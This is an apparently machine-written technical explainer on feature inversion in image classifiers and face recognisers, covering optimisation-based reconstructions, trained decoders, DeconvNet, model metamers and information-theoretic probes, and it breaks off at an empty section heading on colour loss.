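# Feature inversion in image networks: what reconstructions from deeper layers show about what those layers encode

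## What inverting a layer means and what a reconstruction can prove

Feature inversion is a method for examining image networks, the neural networks that classify photographs or recognise faces. An experimenter runs a photograph through the network, keeps only the numbers that one layer computed for it, and works out a new image, called the reconstruction, from those numbers. People conclude that the layer kept the person's identity if the face in the reconstruction is recognisable, and that it discarded the identity if the face is a generic blur. We can state the exact conditions under which the first conclusion is sound, but the second does not follow from a blur.

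Inversion is older than modern networks. Between 2011 and 2013, researchers inverted SIFT and HOG, two hand-designed descriptors that summarise the directions of edges in small patches of an image. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) concluded from that work that neither descriptor is exactly invertible but both retain much of the image. They applied inversion to deep networks by optimising an image until its representation in the network matched that of the original.

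### Layers, activations and embeddings

An image network is a chain of functions called layers. The first layer takes the pixels and outputs a block of numbers, its activations for that image, and each later layer takes the previous layer's activations and outputs its own. A deeper layer is one closer to the output. The network that Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted, a close copy of the 2012 classifier AlexNet, takes a colour picture of 227 by 227 pixels, which is 154,587 numbers. Its first layer outputs a 55 by 55 grid with 96 numbers at each position, or 290,400 in all, which is more than the picture had. The last grid-shaped layer outputs 9,216 numbers. The layers after it output vectors of 4,096 numbers and, finally, 1,000 scores, one for each class. Face recognition systems also use a vector from a deep layer, called an embedding, to represent the whole face.

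Researchers expect deeper layers to drop detail, partly because of the operations the layers perform and partly because of training. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window, and a rectifier (ReLU) turns every negative number into zero. Nash, Kushman and Williams (2018) point out in *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* that a classifier should give the same answer when the object moves a little to the left. Nothing in its training rewards it for preserving the object's exact position. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, states that no function of some data can carry more information about a thing than the data itself does. So in a network whose layers run strictly in sequence, deeper layers cannot recover information that an earlier layer has lost.

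None of this determines how much of the image a layer discards, or which information, so both have to be tested for each layer and network. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, added noise to the activations of VGG19, another classifier, and inverted the result. They recovered the input image almost exactly from the lower and middle layers, even when the noise had reduced the activations' correlation with the originals to only 0.3. The training objective matters as well as the depth. Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025), in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, compared two families of image encoder that differ only in their objective and found that one kept significantly more of the image.

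### A layer that adds two pixels

Suppose a camera has two pixels, x1 and x2, and a layer has a single unit that outputs x1 + x2. For the photograph (7, 3), the layer outputs 10, and anyone inverting the layer has only that 10 to work from.

Every pair of the form (5 + t, 5 − t) would have given 10. Each pair is a pre-image of the activation, meaning an image that produces it. Moving brightness from one pixel to the other leaves the activation unchanged, and such a change is called an invariance of the layer. To return a single picture, an inversion method needs a rule for choosing among the pre-images. This rule is its image prior, which is everything the method assumes or has learned about how images look, apart from the activations.

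A method that returns the pre-image with the smallest norm, that is, the smallest x1² + x2², reconstructs (5, 5). A decoder, a second network trained to turn activations into images, returns (8, 2) if the second pixel was 2 in all its training images. A sampler trained on just two images, (9, 1) and (1, 9), returns one of those and may return the other on the next run. The layer maps all of these images to 10, so the quality of the fit gives no reason to prefer one to another, and in this case none of them is the photograph.

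Medical imaging has the same problem, since a scanner also takes fewer measurements than the picture has unknowns. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (2020) splits an image into a component that the measurements determine and a "null" component that they do not. In the example above, these are (5, 5) and (t, −t). Running the reconstruction through the layer and comparing the result with the original output reveals errors in the determined component, but finding errors in the null component requires the original image.

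Real layers behave like this on a larger scale. Mahendran and Vedaldi printed five visibly different reconstructions of one photograph from the same 1,000 final scores, all practically equivalent to the network. When they weakened their prior considerably, the reconstructions still matched the activations very accurately but barely resembled photographs. Shu (2026) explains in *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* that, in general, matching the activations defines a class of inputs, and the starting point, the course of the optimisation and the prior select one member of it.

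### Present, absent, used

People who say that a layer "encodes" identity may mean different things, so it helps to define three terms. Content is *present* in a layer if some method can recover it from the activations, and *absent* if no method can. It is *used* if the network's output depends on it. In the toy layer, the sum of the pixels is present and, if the pixels can take any combination of brightnesses, the difference between them is absent. Whether the sum is used depends on what the next layer does with it, which reconstructions cannot show.

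Presence also depends on which images can occur. In the earlier world, the second pixel is always 2. If the first can be any whole number from 0 to 7, the decoder subtracts 2 from the sum and gets every new photograph exactly right. It needs the sum to get the first pixel, but it would get the second right without any activation, because that value comes entirely from the prior. In the world of (9, 1) and (1, 9), the sum is always 10, so the sampler is right half the time, as often as if it had ignored the layer.

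A method's prior is fixed before anyone picks the test image, so it cannot vary with the choice. If the reconstructions still show the right face for test images of different people, the activations must have carried the information about which face it was. This is why the results are compared with what the prior achieves alone. If one person fills 90 of 100 test photographs, a method that always produces that person's face succeeds 90% of the time, but its success doesn't show that the activations contain any information about the face.

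The test images have to be held out of training. A large decoder could memorize its training images and use the activations only to identify which one to output. Accurate reconstructions of those images would then show only that their activations differ from one another, not that a new person's face could be recovered from the activations.

### How many bits

The mutual information between an image X and a layer's activations Z is the number of bits about the image that are present in the layer. It equals I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z), where the entropy H(X) is the average number of bits needed to specify which image occurred, and H(X|Z) is the average number still needed once the activations are known.

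Nobody can compute H(X|Z) for a real network, because that would take the true probability p(X|Z) of every image given the activations. But any decoder that outputs probabilities, q(X|Z), gives a bound:

I(X;Z) ≥ H(X) + E[log q(X|Z)]

The last term is the average, over images, of the logarithm (base 2, for bits) of the probability that the decoder gave to the true image. Barber and Agakov derive the inequality in one line in *The IM Algorithm*. The average of log p(X|Z) minus the average of log q(X|Z) is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p and is never negative, so replacing p with q cannot raise the total. The two sides are equal only when the decoder's probabilities are the true ones.

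When the second pixel is always 2 and the eight possible images are equally likely, H(X) is 3 bits. A decoder that subtracts 2 gives the true image probability 1, whose logarithm is 0, so the bound is 3 bits and the layer contains all the information about the image. A bad decoder that ignores the activations and gives each image probability 1/8 has an average log probability of −3, so its bound is 0, even though the same layer still contains all 3 bits.

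A poor decoder can give a negative lower bound on information. In the example with (9, 1) and (1, 9), where the entropy is 1 bit, suppose a decoder always assigns 99% probability to (9, 1). It is badly wrong half the time, so the average base-2 logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct answer is about −3.33, and the bound is 1 − 3.33 = −2.33 bits. This bound is true but useless, because information cannot be negative. A few poor decoders also gave negative bounds in one of Barber and Agakov's experiments.

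The bound requires X to be discrete. If pixels were real numbers of unlimited precision, a layer that computes a fixed function of them would generally carry infinitely many bits about them, and the bound could not be used to compare layers. Nash and colleagues note that digital images avoid this problem because their pixels take a limited set of values; for continuous inputs, one must add noise or round.

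The bound also requires H(X), the entropy of natural photographs, which nobody knows. A second model could estimate it, but such estimates err upwards on average, so the difference would no longer be a guaranteed lower bound. Nash and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by comparing layers, since H(X) is the same for all of them. They trained a separate probabilistic decoder for each layer of some small classifiers and computed the average logarithm on held-out images. The bound generally fell with depth. By far the largest drop came between the first two convolutional layers, although the variety of the decoders' samples seemed, by eye, to increase most in later layers.

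For identity the difficulty with H(X) disappears, because the experimenter decides who is in the test. Write Y for the person and replace the decoder with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the person from the activations:

I(Y;Z) ≥ H(Y) + E[log q(Y|Z)]

The last term, with its sign reversed, is the probe's cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. With 100 equally likely people, H(Y) is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. If the probe's cross-entropy on held-out photographs is 5 bits, the layer contains at least 1.64 bits of information about identity. A blind guess among 32 people also has 5 bits of uncertainty, so the probe has in effect narrowed the field from 100 people to 32. This is far from naming anyone, but it refutes the claim that the layer has lost all information about identity.

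In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) state this version of the bound for language models. They argue that researchers measuring how much information is present should use the best probe available, because a better probe can only bring the bound closer to the true value. Many researchers instead prefer simple probes, because they fear that a powerful one will learn the task by itself. The argument seems right for measuring presence, but it leaves open how easily the rest of the network could access the information. It also leaves open where the 1.64 bits came from, since they may be information about coats if each of the 100 people always wears the same one.

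### What it takes to show absence

A probe that does no better than chance on the same 100 people has a cross-entropy of 6.64 bits or more, and the bound it gives is zero or negative. This does not show that the layer contains no identity information, because another probe may get 5 bits from the same activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, attributes low accuracy either to missing information or to a probe that is not expressive enough. A failed reconstruction has the same two possible explanations and a third, that the prior pulled the picture towards a typical face. Getting a generic face from inverting a gender classifier therefore reveals very little about whether identity is still there.

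Proving that information is absent from a layer's activations requires an upper bound on the information they contain, or an argument from the layer's structure. Nash and colleagues explain that the usual way to get an upper bound is to add noise to the activations and estimate their density, but that standard density estimates deteriorate badly with so many dimensions. Structural arguments are better where they are available. The toy layer computes a sum, so two photographs with the same sum can't be told apart from its output alone. Finding two photographs that produce the same activations in a real layer would prove only that those two can't be told apart from the activations. Proving that a property in general can't be recovered from them would take much more.

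Even a structural argument requires care about exactly what information is absent. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a decoder on HOG and SIFT descriptors computed from greyscale images. The descriptors contain no colour, yet the reconstructions often had green grass and blue sky, because the decoder had learned what colour usually goes with a texture. In images of people, it sometimes left areas grey and occasionally produced the wrong colour. The descriptors therefore share some mutual information with colour, since texture predicts colour. But they cannot carry information about colour that is missing from the greyscale image, such as which of two equally bright coats was red, so the colour of a red coat in a reconstruction is a guess.

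### What it takes to show use

A layer can contain perfectly recoverable content that makes no difference to the output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a small network that takes three numbers, i, j and k. Its hidden layer computes i + j, i + j + k, and k, and its output copies the second of these. A probe on the first hidden unit recovers i + j without error, but setting that unit to any other value would not change the output.

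Evidence that the network uses the information therefore has to come from an intervention. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual approach, in which researchers selectively remove or change the information and check whether the later computation changes as expected.

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer, which carries one vector (a token) for each image patch through its layers, along with an extra token that collects the answer. They trained it to count between one and ten black shapes until it made no mistakes. They then ran it on an image with two shapes and again with one shape deleted, and copied the remaining shape's activations from the first run into the second. In the final layers, this did not change the answer, although linear probes could read the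 total count from the shapes' tokens there with more than 90% accuracy. By that depth, the background tokens also carry the count, so changing one token leaves other copies in place. The experiment shows that the network did not depend on that token, but it is weaker evidence that the network had stopped using the count in the patch tokens as a whole.

In the middle layers they found the reverse. The probes did poorly, but copying one token changed the answer from one to two. A model can't use information that isn't present, so the token probably held rough information about the count, perhaps in a form that a linear probe cannot read. With three or four shapes, the copying sometimes moved the answer only part of the way.

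### Why DeconvNet answers a different question

The proof of presence assumed that the reconstruction depends on the test image only through the activations under study. DeconvNet, a well-known visualisation method, breaks that condition, but its pictures look so much like reconstructions that people easily mistake them for reconstructions. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) introduced the method to show what in an image excites a given unit. It runs the image forward, sets every activation in the layer to zero except the one of interest, and works back to the pixels through reversed versions of the layers.

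Max-pooling has no inverse, because the largest value in a window does not show where in the window it was. DeconvNet therefore records the position of each maximum during the forward pass, in what Zeiler and Fergus call switches, and uses these positions to place the values during reconstruction. The first pooling layer of their network alone has 290,400 switches, each recording a position in a 3 by 3 window. This information comes from the original image and bypasses the deep layer. Zeiler and Fergus say that the reconstruction resembles a small piece of the input because the switches are specific to that input. If a face appears in the reconstruction, its shape may have come from the switches.

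Later analysis supports this. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) shows that, apart from how it handles rectifiers, DeconvNet computes a gradient, which measures how sensitive the unit is to each pixel. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that DeconvNet approximately recovers the input in a network with random weights and max-pooling, whichever class score it starts from. An untrained network has learned nothing about faces, so the recovered detail cannot be evidence of what a network learned in training.

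DeconvNet is still informative about where in this photograph the unit's excitation came from. Zeiler and Fergus checked this by sliding a grey square over the image, and the unit's activity dropped sharply when the square covered the region DeconvNet had picked out.

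## Reconstructing an image by optimisation

The simplest way to invert a layer is to start from random noise and change its pixels little by little until the layer's activations match those for the original photograph. This requires no second network or training images. Unlike DeconvNet, it uses nothing from the photograph except its activations at that layer. Mahendran and Vedaldi set out the standard version in 2014, and later work mostly changes the image prior or leaves it out.

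### The objective

Write Φ(x) for the activations that an image x produces at the chosen layer, and Φ₀ for those of the photograph. The method searches for the x that makes this sum as small as possible:

E(x) = ‖Φ(σx) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λₐ A(x) + λᵥ V(x)

The first term is the mismatch between the two sets of activations. Dividing by ‖Φ₀‖² puts it on a similar scale for every layer, with 0 for a perfect match and 1 for an image whose activations are all zero. The constant σ is the average norm of a natural image, so the optimiser can work with an x of norm about 1 while the network still receives brightness values of the usual size.

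The other two terms are the image prior. A(x), the α-norm term, is the sum of |xᵢ|^α over all pixel values, measured from the mean. Mahendran and Vedaldi set α to 6, so doubling a pixel's distance from the mean multiplies its penalty by 64. The term therefore penalises extreme values far more than ordinary ones, which keeps the brightness within the range of a photograph.

V(x) is the total variation, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels:

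V(x) = Σ [(x(i, j+1) − x(i, j))² + (x(i+1, j) − x(i, j))²]^(β/2)

The sum runs over all positions and, in a colour image, over each channel. It is zero for a uniform image and large for noise. The exponent β, usually between 1 and 2, determines how much more the sum penalises a sharp edge than a gradual change of the same size.

Mahendran and Vedaldi start with a rule of thumb for the weights, which is that each prior term should be about 1 for a plausible image, making it comparable with the mismatch. If the image has H by W pixels and its values lie within B of the mean (128 in most implementations), this gives λₐ ≈ σ^α / (HW·B^α). Neighbouring pixels differ by much less than the full range, so for total variation they replace B with a small fraction of it, such as 1%, which gives λᵥ ≈ σ^β / (HW·(0.01B)^β). In the experiments they kept λₐ fixed and chose λᵥ separately for three groups of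 layers, partly from the measured fit and partly by looking at the reconstructed images.

The search uses gradient descent. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, calculates how each pixel affects E, while the network's weights stay fixed. Each move equals 0.9 times the previous move minus the learning rate times the gradient. This carry-over, called momentum, smooths the path. After a few hundred steps, the learning rate was cut tenfold, and the search continued until the result settled.

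The two-pixel layer that outputs x1 + x2 shows where each part of the result comes from. Suppose the photograph is (7, 3), so the target is 10, and the noise starts at (2, 1). Both pixels affect the sum equally, so without a prior the descent raises them equally and stops at (5.5, 4.5). The sum now matches the activation, but the difference of 1 between the pixels is left over from the noise. Adding a total-variation term removes that difference, so the result is (5, 5) from any start, which still doesn't match the photograph.

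### From the first layer to the last

Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted each of the 20 steps of their AlexNet-type network for 100 photographs not used in its training. They measured the error as the distance remaining between the activations of the reconstruction and those of the original, as a percentage of the average distance between the activations of two different test photographs. The table gives this error for some layers under three weights on total variation, with the weight they chose for each layer in bold. The conv layers are convolutional, fc6 and fc7 output 4,096 numbers each, and fc8 outputs the 1,000 class scores.

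| Layer | λᵥ = 0.5 | λᵥ = 5 | λᵥ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | **10.0%** | 20.2% | 40.8% |
| conv3 | 14.5% | **14.4%** | 25.6% |
| conv5 | 12.6% | 15.4% | **25.7%** |
| fc6 | 12.4% | 14.2% | **18.6%** |
| fc7 | 12.8% | 15.4% | **17.1%** |
| fc8 | 5.3% | 5.9% | **8.5%** |

Reconstructions from the first few layers matched the photograph almost exactly, and those from all the convolutional layers were faithful but increasingly fuzzy with depth. From fc6 onwards, the reconstructions were arrangements of parts similar but not identical to those in the original. A flamingo reconstructed from the deepest layer appeared as several copies at different positions and sizes. The result at this depth depends a lot on the random starting point, and Mahendran and Vedaldi got five visibly different pictures from the same 1,000 scores by varying it. Some distinctive features of an abstract pattern that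 belongs to none of the 1,000 classes survived in the deepest reconstructions, so these layers encode more than the name of a class.

The pictures in the last row have the smallest errors even though they look least like the photograph, because the error measures only how closely their activations match the photograph's.

The weight chosen for the smoothness prior rises a hundredfold from the first layers to the last, so the prior may cause some of the extra blur in reconstructions from deeper layers. A comparison of layers should therefore include at least one series of reconstructions with the weight held constant.

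Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) applied the method to deeper networks in a longer study, *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*. In reconstructions from one late layer of VGG-VD-16, a monkey's eye was about 20% larger than in the photograph, and the patches of an abstract painting were about 70% larger. Some deep reconstructions also had large green areas. Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute the green to the network, because their prior treats all colour channels alike. That reasoning is sensible, but a green pre-image doesn't show that the layer has lost the true colour. Trained decoders recover colour from comparable layers, and the next section discusses this conflict.

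The same procedure can invert part of a layer by computing the mismatch over only the selected activations. When Mahendran and Vedaldi used only the central 5 by 5 positions of a layer, the prior flattened the parts of the image that those activations didn't constrain. The patch that remained was sometimes much smaller than the area that could in theory have influenced the activations. They also inverted two groups of channels that the network keeps separate in its early layers. Reconstructions from one group showed mostly blurred colour, while those from the other showed mostly fine differences in brightness.

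### Spikes, washed-out edges and poor stopping points

With β = 1, the reconstructions contained small bright or dark spikes. At this setting, the prior penalises sharp and gradual changes equally. If a row of pixels goes from brightness 0 to 10, one jump of 10 adds 10 to the penalty, and so do ten steps of 1. Layers that pool or skip positions sample the image only at certain points. The image that matches such a layer's output with the lowest penalty is nearly flat, with an abrupt peak at each sampled point, because a peak with a small perimeter adds little to the total. Spikes at regular intervals are therefore a sign of the prior interacting with the layer's sampling, and they shouldn't count as texture that the layer encodes.

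With β = 2, the penalty is 100 for the single jump and still 10 in total for the ten small steps. The spikes disappear, but real edges blur too, because a ramp now has a much lower penalty than a jump. At β = 1.5, the penalty for the jump is about 32. The 2015 study found that both 1.5 and 2 removed the spikes and gave a blurrier picture than 1. It also added jitter, a small random shift of the image before each step, which generally makes the result crisper. But crispness is a poor guide to accuracy. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), on the related method of activation maximisation, reports that jitter leaves unnatural colours and repeated fragments that don't form a sensible whole.

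Gradient descent can also stop at a local minimum, where every small change increases E although a better image exists elsewhere. To test for this, Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted 24 photographs from 24 random starts each. The final errors for a photograph typically varied by about 0.02 or less, except under the strongest prior at very deep layers. One run is therefore unlikely to be much worse than the others because of its start, but all 24 could have stopped at equally poor solutions.

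The experimenter can make a stricter check by computing E for the original photograph. Its mismatch is zero, so its E is only the prior term. If this value is lower than the reconstruction's E, the optimiser has missed a better solution. If it is higher, the prior term is larger for the original than for the reconstruction, and more steps won't help.

Weakening the prior has the opposite drawback, because it allows matching images that hardly look like photographs. In the 2015 study, 13 people compared pairs of reconstructions made with no prior, a weak prior or a strong one, and picked the reconstruction whose content was easier to understand. Some prior always helped, and for very deep layers a strong one helped most. The comparison tested only how easy the content was to understand, so it gives no reason to think that the content came from the layer.

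### Model metamers

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) use the term "model metamers" for images reconstructed without an added prior. In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that a person cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same colour. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations as a photograph at some stage of a network, whatever it looks like to people.

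Each optimisation started from noise and ran for 24,000 steps of gradient descent, minimising only the mismatch between the image's activations and the photograph's. An image entered the experiment only if it passed two tests. Its activations had to match the photograph's more closely than chance on three measures, judged against a million random pairs of training images, and the network had to assign it to the same category as the photograph, out of 16. Without these tests, an unrecognisable picture might just be the result of a failed optimisation.

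Participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds, then a noise mask, and then chose one of the 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle or clock. Guessing would be right about 6% of the time. For all ten standard networks tested, people recognised metamers from early stages well but did worse with depth, falling nearly to chance at the last stages. The networks still classified the same images correctly. The quality of the match did not predict which metamers people could recognise.

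Networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did networks trained to rely less on texture. Feather and colleagues also tried Mahendran and Vedaldi's two prior terms on a standard AlexNet. People recognised more of the resulting images, though still far fewer than natural photographs, and the activations tended to match those of the original images less well.

The late stages still encode the object's category even when reconstructions from them are unrecognisable, because the network's own classifier computes the category from those activations. The metamers show that the layer barely distinguishes the photograph from a particular noise-like image. Such images don't occur among photographs, so this doesn't harm the network's performance in ordinary use.

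Many of these invariances are specific to one network. Other networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet-50, a widely used classifier. The metamers that other networks did recognise were largely those that people also recognised. Feather and colleagues caution that their optimisation may not sample all of a network's metamers evenly, so differences between two networks could partly reflect which metamers the optimisation reaches.

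Adversarial training made the metamers much easier to recognise. At each step, adversarial training searches for a tiny change to the image that pushes the network towards a wrong answer, then trains the network to give the right answer for the changed image. Training on random changes of the same size did not have the same benefit. But late-stage metamers from adversarially trained networks were still less recognisable than photographs, and among 25 such networks, a network's robustness did not significantly predict how recognisable its metamers were.

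### Does a robust network give a truer picture?

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, inverted adversarially trained networks without an image prior. They started from an unrelated photograph or from noise and adjusted it to minimise the distance between its activations and the target image's, using the layer just before the class scores in a ResNet-50. With a robust network, the result looked like the target, even for objects from classes outside the training set, whereas with a standard network it often still looked like the starting image.

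Adding a third pixel to the toy camera helps explain the difference. The layer now outputs x1 + x2 + 100·x3, and the target is again 10. Starting from (2, 1, 0), the descent changes mainly the third pixel, because that pixel has by far the largest effect on the output. The third pixel rises by about 0.07, while the other two move by less than 0.001. The activation now matches the target, and the picture looks unchanged. An adversary could use the same sensitivity to alter the network's output, so adversarial training reduces the weight of 100. Once that weight is small, the descent can reach the target only by changing x1 and x2 visibly.

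Engstrom and colleagues measured this by limiting how far the image could move from its starting point. In standard networks, a small change was enough to bring the image's activations close to the target's. Robust networks required a very large limit, far beyond the size of the changes used in their training. They suggest that, for robust networks, images may need similar content to have similar activations.

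In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) tested that idea by inverting the same networks in three ways: without a prior, with a prior that favours natural-looking images, and with an adversarial term that favours images that look unlike the target while their activations still match. They then used LPIPS, an automatic measure of perceptual distance, to compute how often the result was closer to the target than to the starting noise.

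For a standard ResNet-50, this share was 0% without a prior and 16% with the natural-image prior. For a robust ResNet-50, it fell from 51% without a prior to 14% with the adversarial term, and for a robust ResNet-18 it fell from 42% to 0.3%. So even robust networks have matching images that look unlike the target by this measure. One weakness is that the adversarial term maximises the same LPIPS distance used to score the result, and LPIPS is computed by a network. Nanda and colleagues asked people to judge only the images made without a prior.

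In those human judgments, people decided whether a reconstruction was closer to the target or to the starting noise, and they chose the target for 99.5% of the images from the robust ResNet-50. This is much easier than naming one of 16 categories after a 300-millisecond glimpse, so the result is compatible with the imperfect recognition that Feather and colleagues found. Even on this easier question, robustness didn't guarantee success. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, people chose the target for 96% of the images from a robust ResNet-18 but only 39% of those from a robust VGG16, although the two networks withstood attacks about equally well.

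Engstrom and colleagues argue that inversions made with priors are not fully faithful to the model. They are right that a recognisable picture made without a prior is better evidence about the robust network, because its content can't have come from an assumption about natural images. This remains true even though other, stranger pre-images exist. Those pre-images are evidence against a different claim, that the layer ignores only the differences that people also ignore.

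The clearer reconstructions from an adversarially trained network are not better evidence of what a standard network encodes. Adversarial training produces different weights and a different function. In Nanda and colleagues' tests, the robust ResNet-50 classified 63% of ImageNet photographs correctly, against 76% for the standard one. Retraining a deployed face recogniser for robustness and inverting the new network therefore wouldn't establish what the original retains.

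### Noisy activations and the failure on CLIP

In 2025, Onoo and colleagues reported recovering images from noisy activations using the same basic search with a different prior. An untrained convolutional network generates the picture from a fixed random input, and the optimiser adjusts that network's weights instead of the pixels. This "deep image prior" tends to suppress fine-grained noise without being trained on other photographs.

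No image is likely to produce the noisy activations exactly, so the optimisation searches for the image whose activations are closest to them. This works in early layers because their activations are redundant. A 224 by 224 pixel image consists of about 150,000 numbers, and the first layer of VGG19 outputs about 3.2 million. Because many activations constrain each pixel, random errors in them largely cancel out.

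Onoo and colleagues measured each layer's tolerance as the largest disturbance from which they could still recover the picture to within a correlation distance (1 minus the correlation) of 0.1. The average was 0.81 for the first layer, 0.73 for conv3_1, 0.40 for conv4_1 and 0.11 for conv5_1. When they removed VGG19, added the noise directly to the pixels and used only the prior to remove it, the tolerance was 0.32. The prior alone therefore can't explain the results for the lower and middle layers. Tolerance was lower at conv5_1 than for the pixels, so a rough match that would be harmless in an early layer may correspond to a visibly wrong picture at conv5_1.

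Images of pure random noise had a tolerance of zero at every layer. Onoo and colleagues connect this with how well the network has learned a kind of input. The prior seems at least as likely a cause, since it steers reconstructions away from noise. Nanda and colleagues found that reconstructions using their natural-image prior also failed for noisy targets.

The most puzzling result concerns CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. With the deep image prior, reconstructions from its larger version were unstable and often came out as a single flat colour, whichever layer supplied the activations. Yet the same study reports accurate recovery from CLIP's lower layers in its overall measurements, so the flat pictures alone are weak evidence that CLIP discards almost everything about an image.

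That conclusion holds only if the flat picture's activations closely match the target. The original photograph produces the undisturbed target activations exactly, so a solution with zero mismatch exists. If the flat picture has a large mismatch, the optimiser has failed to find a better solution, and its result is not evidence about what CLIP retains. If the mismatch is close to zero, the layer gives the flat picture and the photograph nearly the same activations. This would be surprising, because CLIP's final output differs between a photograph of a dog and a blank orange square, so the earlier layers' activations must also differ, at least slightly.

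The optimiser is therefore the more likely cause, although the published comparison doesn't settle this. Onoo and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of steps for all their image models, and they ran the version that optimises pixels directly only on VGG19. Running that version on CLIP, with several learning rates and starts, would help separate the effect of the prior from that of the search. The generating network could also be fitted to the photograph itself and its output passed through CLIP. If that output matches the target activations better than the flat picture does, the network could produce a better solution than the search found. Such reruns are fairly quick. Inverting one VGG19 layer for one image at ten noise levels took about 20 minutes on a single V100 graphics processor.

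## Reconstructing an image with a trained decoder

Optimisation starts again from noise for every photograph and relies on a hand-designed image prior. Training a decoder is slow, but it happens only once. The experimenter runs a large set of photographs through the network under study, stores each one with its activations, and trains a second network to turn the activations back into the photograph. Each reconstruction then takes a single pass through the decoder. In 2015 Dosovitskiy and Brox reported about 5 milliseconds per image, against 6 seconds for Mahendran and Vedaldi's optimisation. The decoder also needs no gradients from the network under study. But it learns its image prior from the training photographs, and nobody can inspect that prior as they can a total-variation term.

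### Why the output is an average

Dosovitskiy and Brox trained their decoders to minimise the squared distance between the output and the photograph. Take all the photographs that produce some particular activations, and let m be their average, with each photograph weighted by how often it occurs. If the decoder outputs f for these activations, its expected error is

E‖x − f‖² = E‖x − m‖² + ‖m − f‖²

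where x ranges over those photographs. The cross term vanishes because the differences x − m average to zero. The first term on the right is the spread of the photographs around their average, which the decoder can't change. The second term is zero only if f = m, so the best possible decoder returns the average. Dosovitskiy and Brox call this average the expected pre-image.

The expected pre-image that this decoder returns is often not an actual pre-image. For the two-pixel camera whose only possible photographs are (9, 1) and (1, 9), the decoder returns (5, 5) if both are equally common, and (7, 3) if (9, 1) is three times as common. The camera could never take either picture. Both are still pre-images because they add up to 10, but only because the layer is a plain sum. If the layer output the larger of the two pixels, as max-pooling does, both photographs would give 9, while (5, 5) would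 give 5.

*VFMF* (Boduljak, Lan and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect in models that forecast the features of future video frames. With squared error, the forecasts become smoother as the model is given fewer earlier frames.

The average is sharp where the fitting photographs agree and blurred where they differ, so Dosovitskiy and Brox treat the amount of blur as a measure of the layer's invariance. This is reasonable for an ideal decoder. A real decoder also has some of the second error term, and one that is too small or trained on too few photographs produces blur that looks the same. Training a larger decoder or using more photographs, with the activations unchanged, can reveal this, because any blur that disappears came from the old decoder.

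Even an ideal decoder can omit content that the layer retains. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, give the example of a black-and-white zebra pattern. Compared with the original pattern, a uniform grey image has half the error of a copy shifted by one stripe. If a layer records the stripes and their width but not whether the first one is black or white, a decoder trained to minimize squared error returns plain grey, even though the activations encode the stripes.

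### What the decoder recovered from AlexNet

Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a separate decoder for each layer of AlexNet and tested it on held-out photographs. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers looked very similar to the originals but lost fine detail with depth. Quality dropped noticeably between conv5, the last grid-shaped layer, and fc6, the first to output a single vector. Reconstructions from fc8, the 1,000 class scores, were blurry but still had the right colours and showed large objects in roughly the right places.

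Dosovitskiy and Brox measured reconstruction error by dividing the pixel distance between the reconstruction and the original by the average distance between two different test photographs. In their 2015 paper, they described the error at fc6 as roughly twice that at conv5. A year later, they reported a smaller rise for the same method, from 35% at conv5 to 51% at fc6, followed by 56% at fc7 and 58% at fc8.

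Returning some other photograph would score 100% on this scale, so 100% is very easy to beat. The squared distance between two random photographs is, on average, twice the squared distance from one photograph to the average of them all. A decoder that ignored the activations and always returned that average would therefore score about 71% (1/√2). The 58% for fc8 is about 13 points lower than this, compared with 42 points lower than 100%.

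Reconstructions from fc6 hardly depend on the exact values of its activations. Dosovitskiy and Brox replaced every non-zero activation in the layer with the same fixed value, leaving only the pattern of zeros and non-zeros, and the reconstructions hardly changed. That pattern has one bit for each of the layer's 4,096 activations, so it can carry at most 512 bytes. Setting a random half of the activations to zero did more damage. Setting the smaller half to zero and then making the rest equal did little, so the sizes of the activations may mainly indicate which ones matter.

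Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained autoencoders, in which AlexNet's own weights could change to make reconstruction easier. The autoencoders had much lower errors at the deeper layers, and their reconstructions from conv5 were almost perfect. This shows that the layers are large enough to hold far more of the image than can be recovered from them when AlexNet is trained for classification. Dosovitskiy and Brox estimate how much information that training loses by comparing the error with the classification weights to the error with the autoencoder. This probably overestimates the loss, because an autoencoder can also learn to store information in a form that is easier to decode.

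*UniSpace* (2026) describes a similar experiment on a transformer, whose first step turns each patch of the image into a vector. When this trained step was replaced with a random one and all the later blocks were kept frozen, identical decoders recovered more pixel detail from the deep layers. The later blocks can evidently carry such detail, even though decoders recover less of it when the network runs normally.

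### Why optimisation lost the colour

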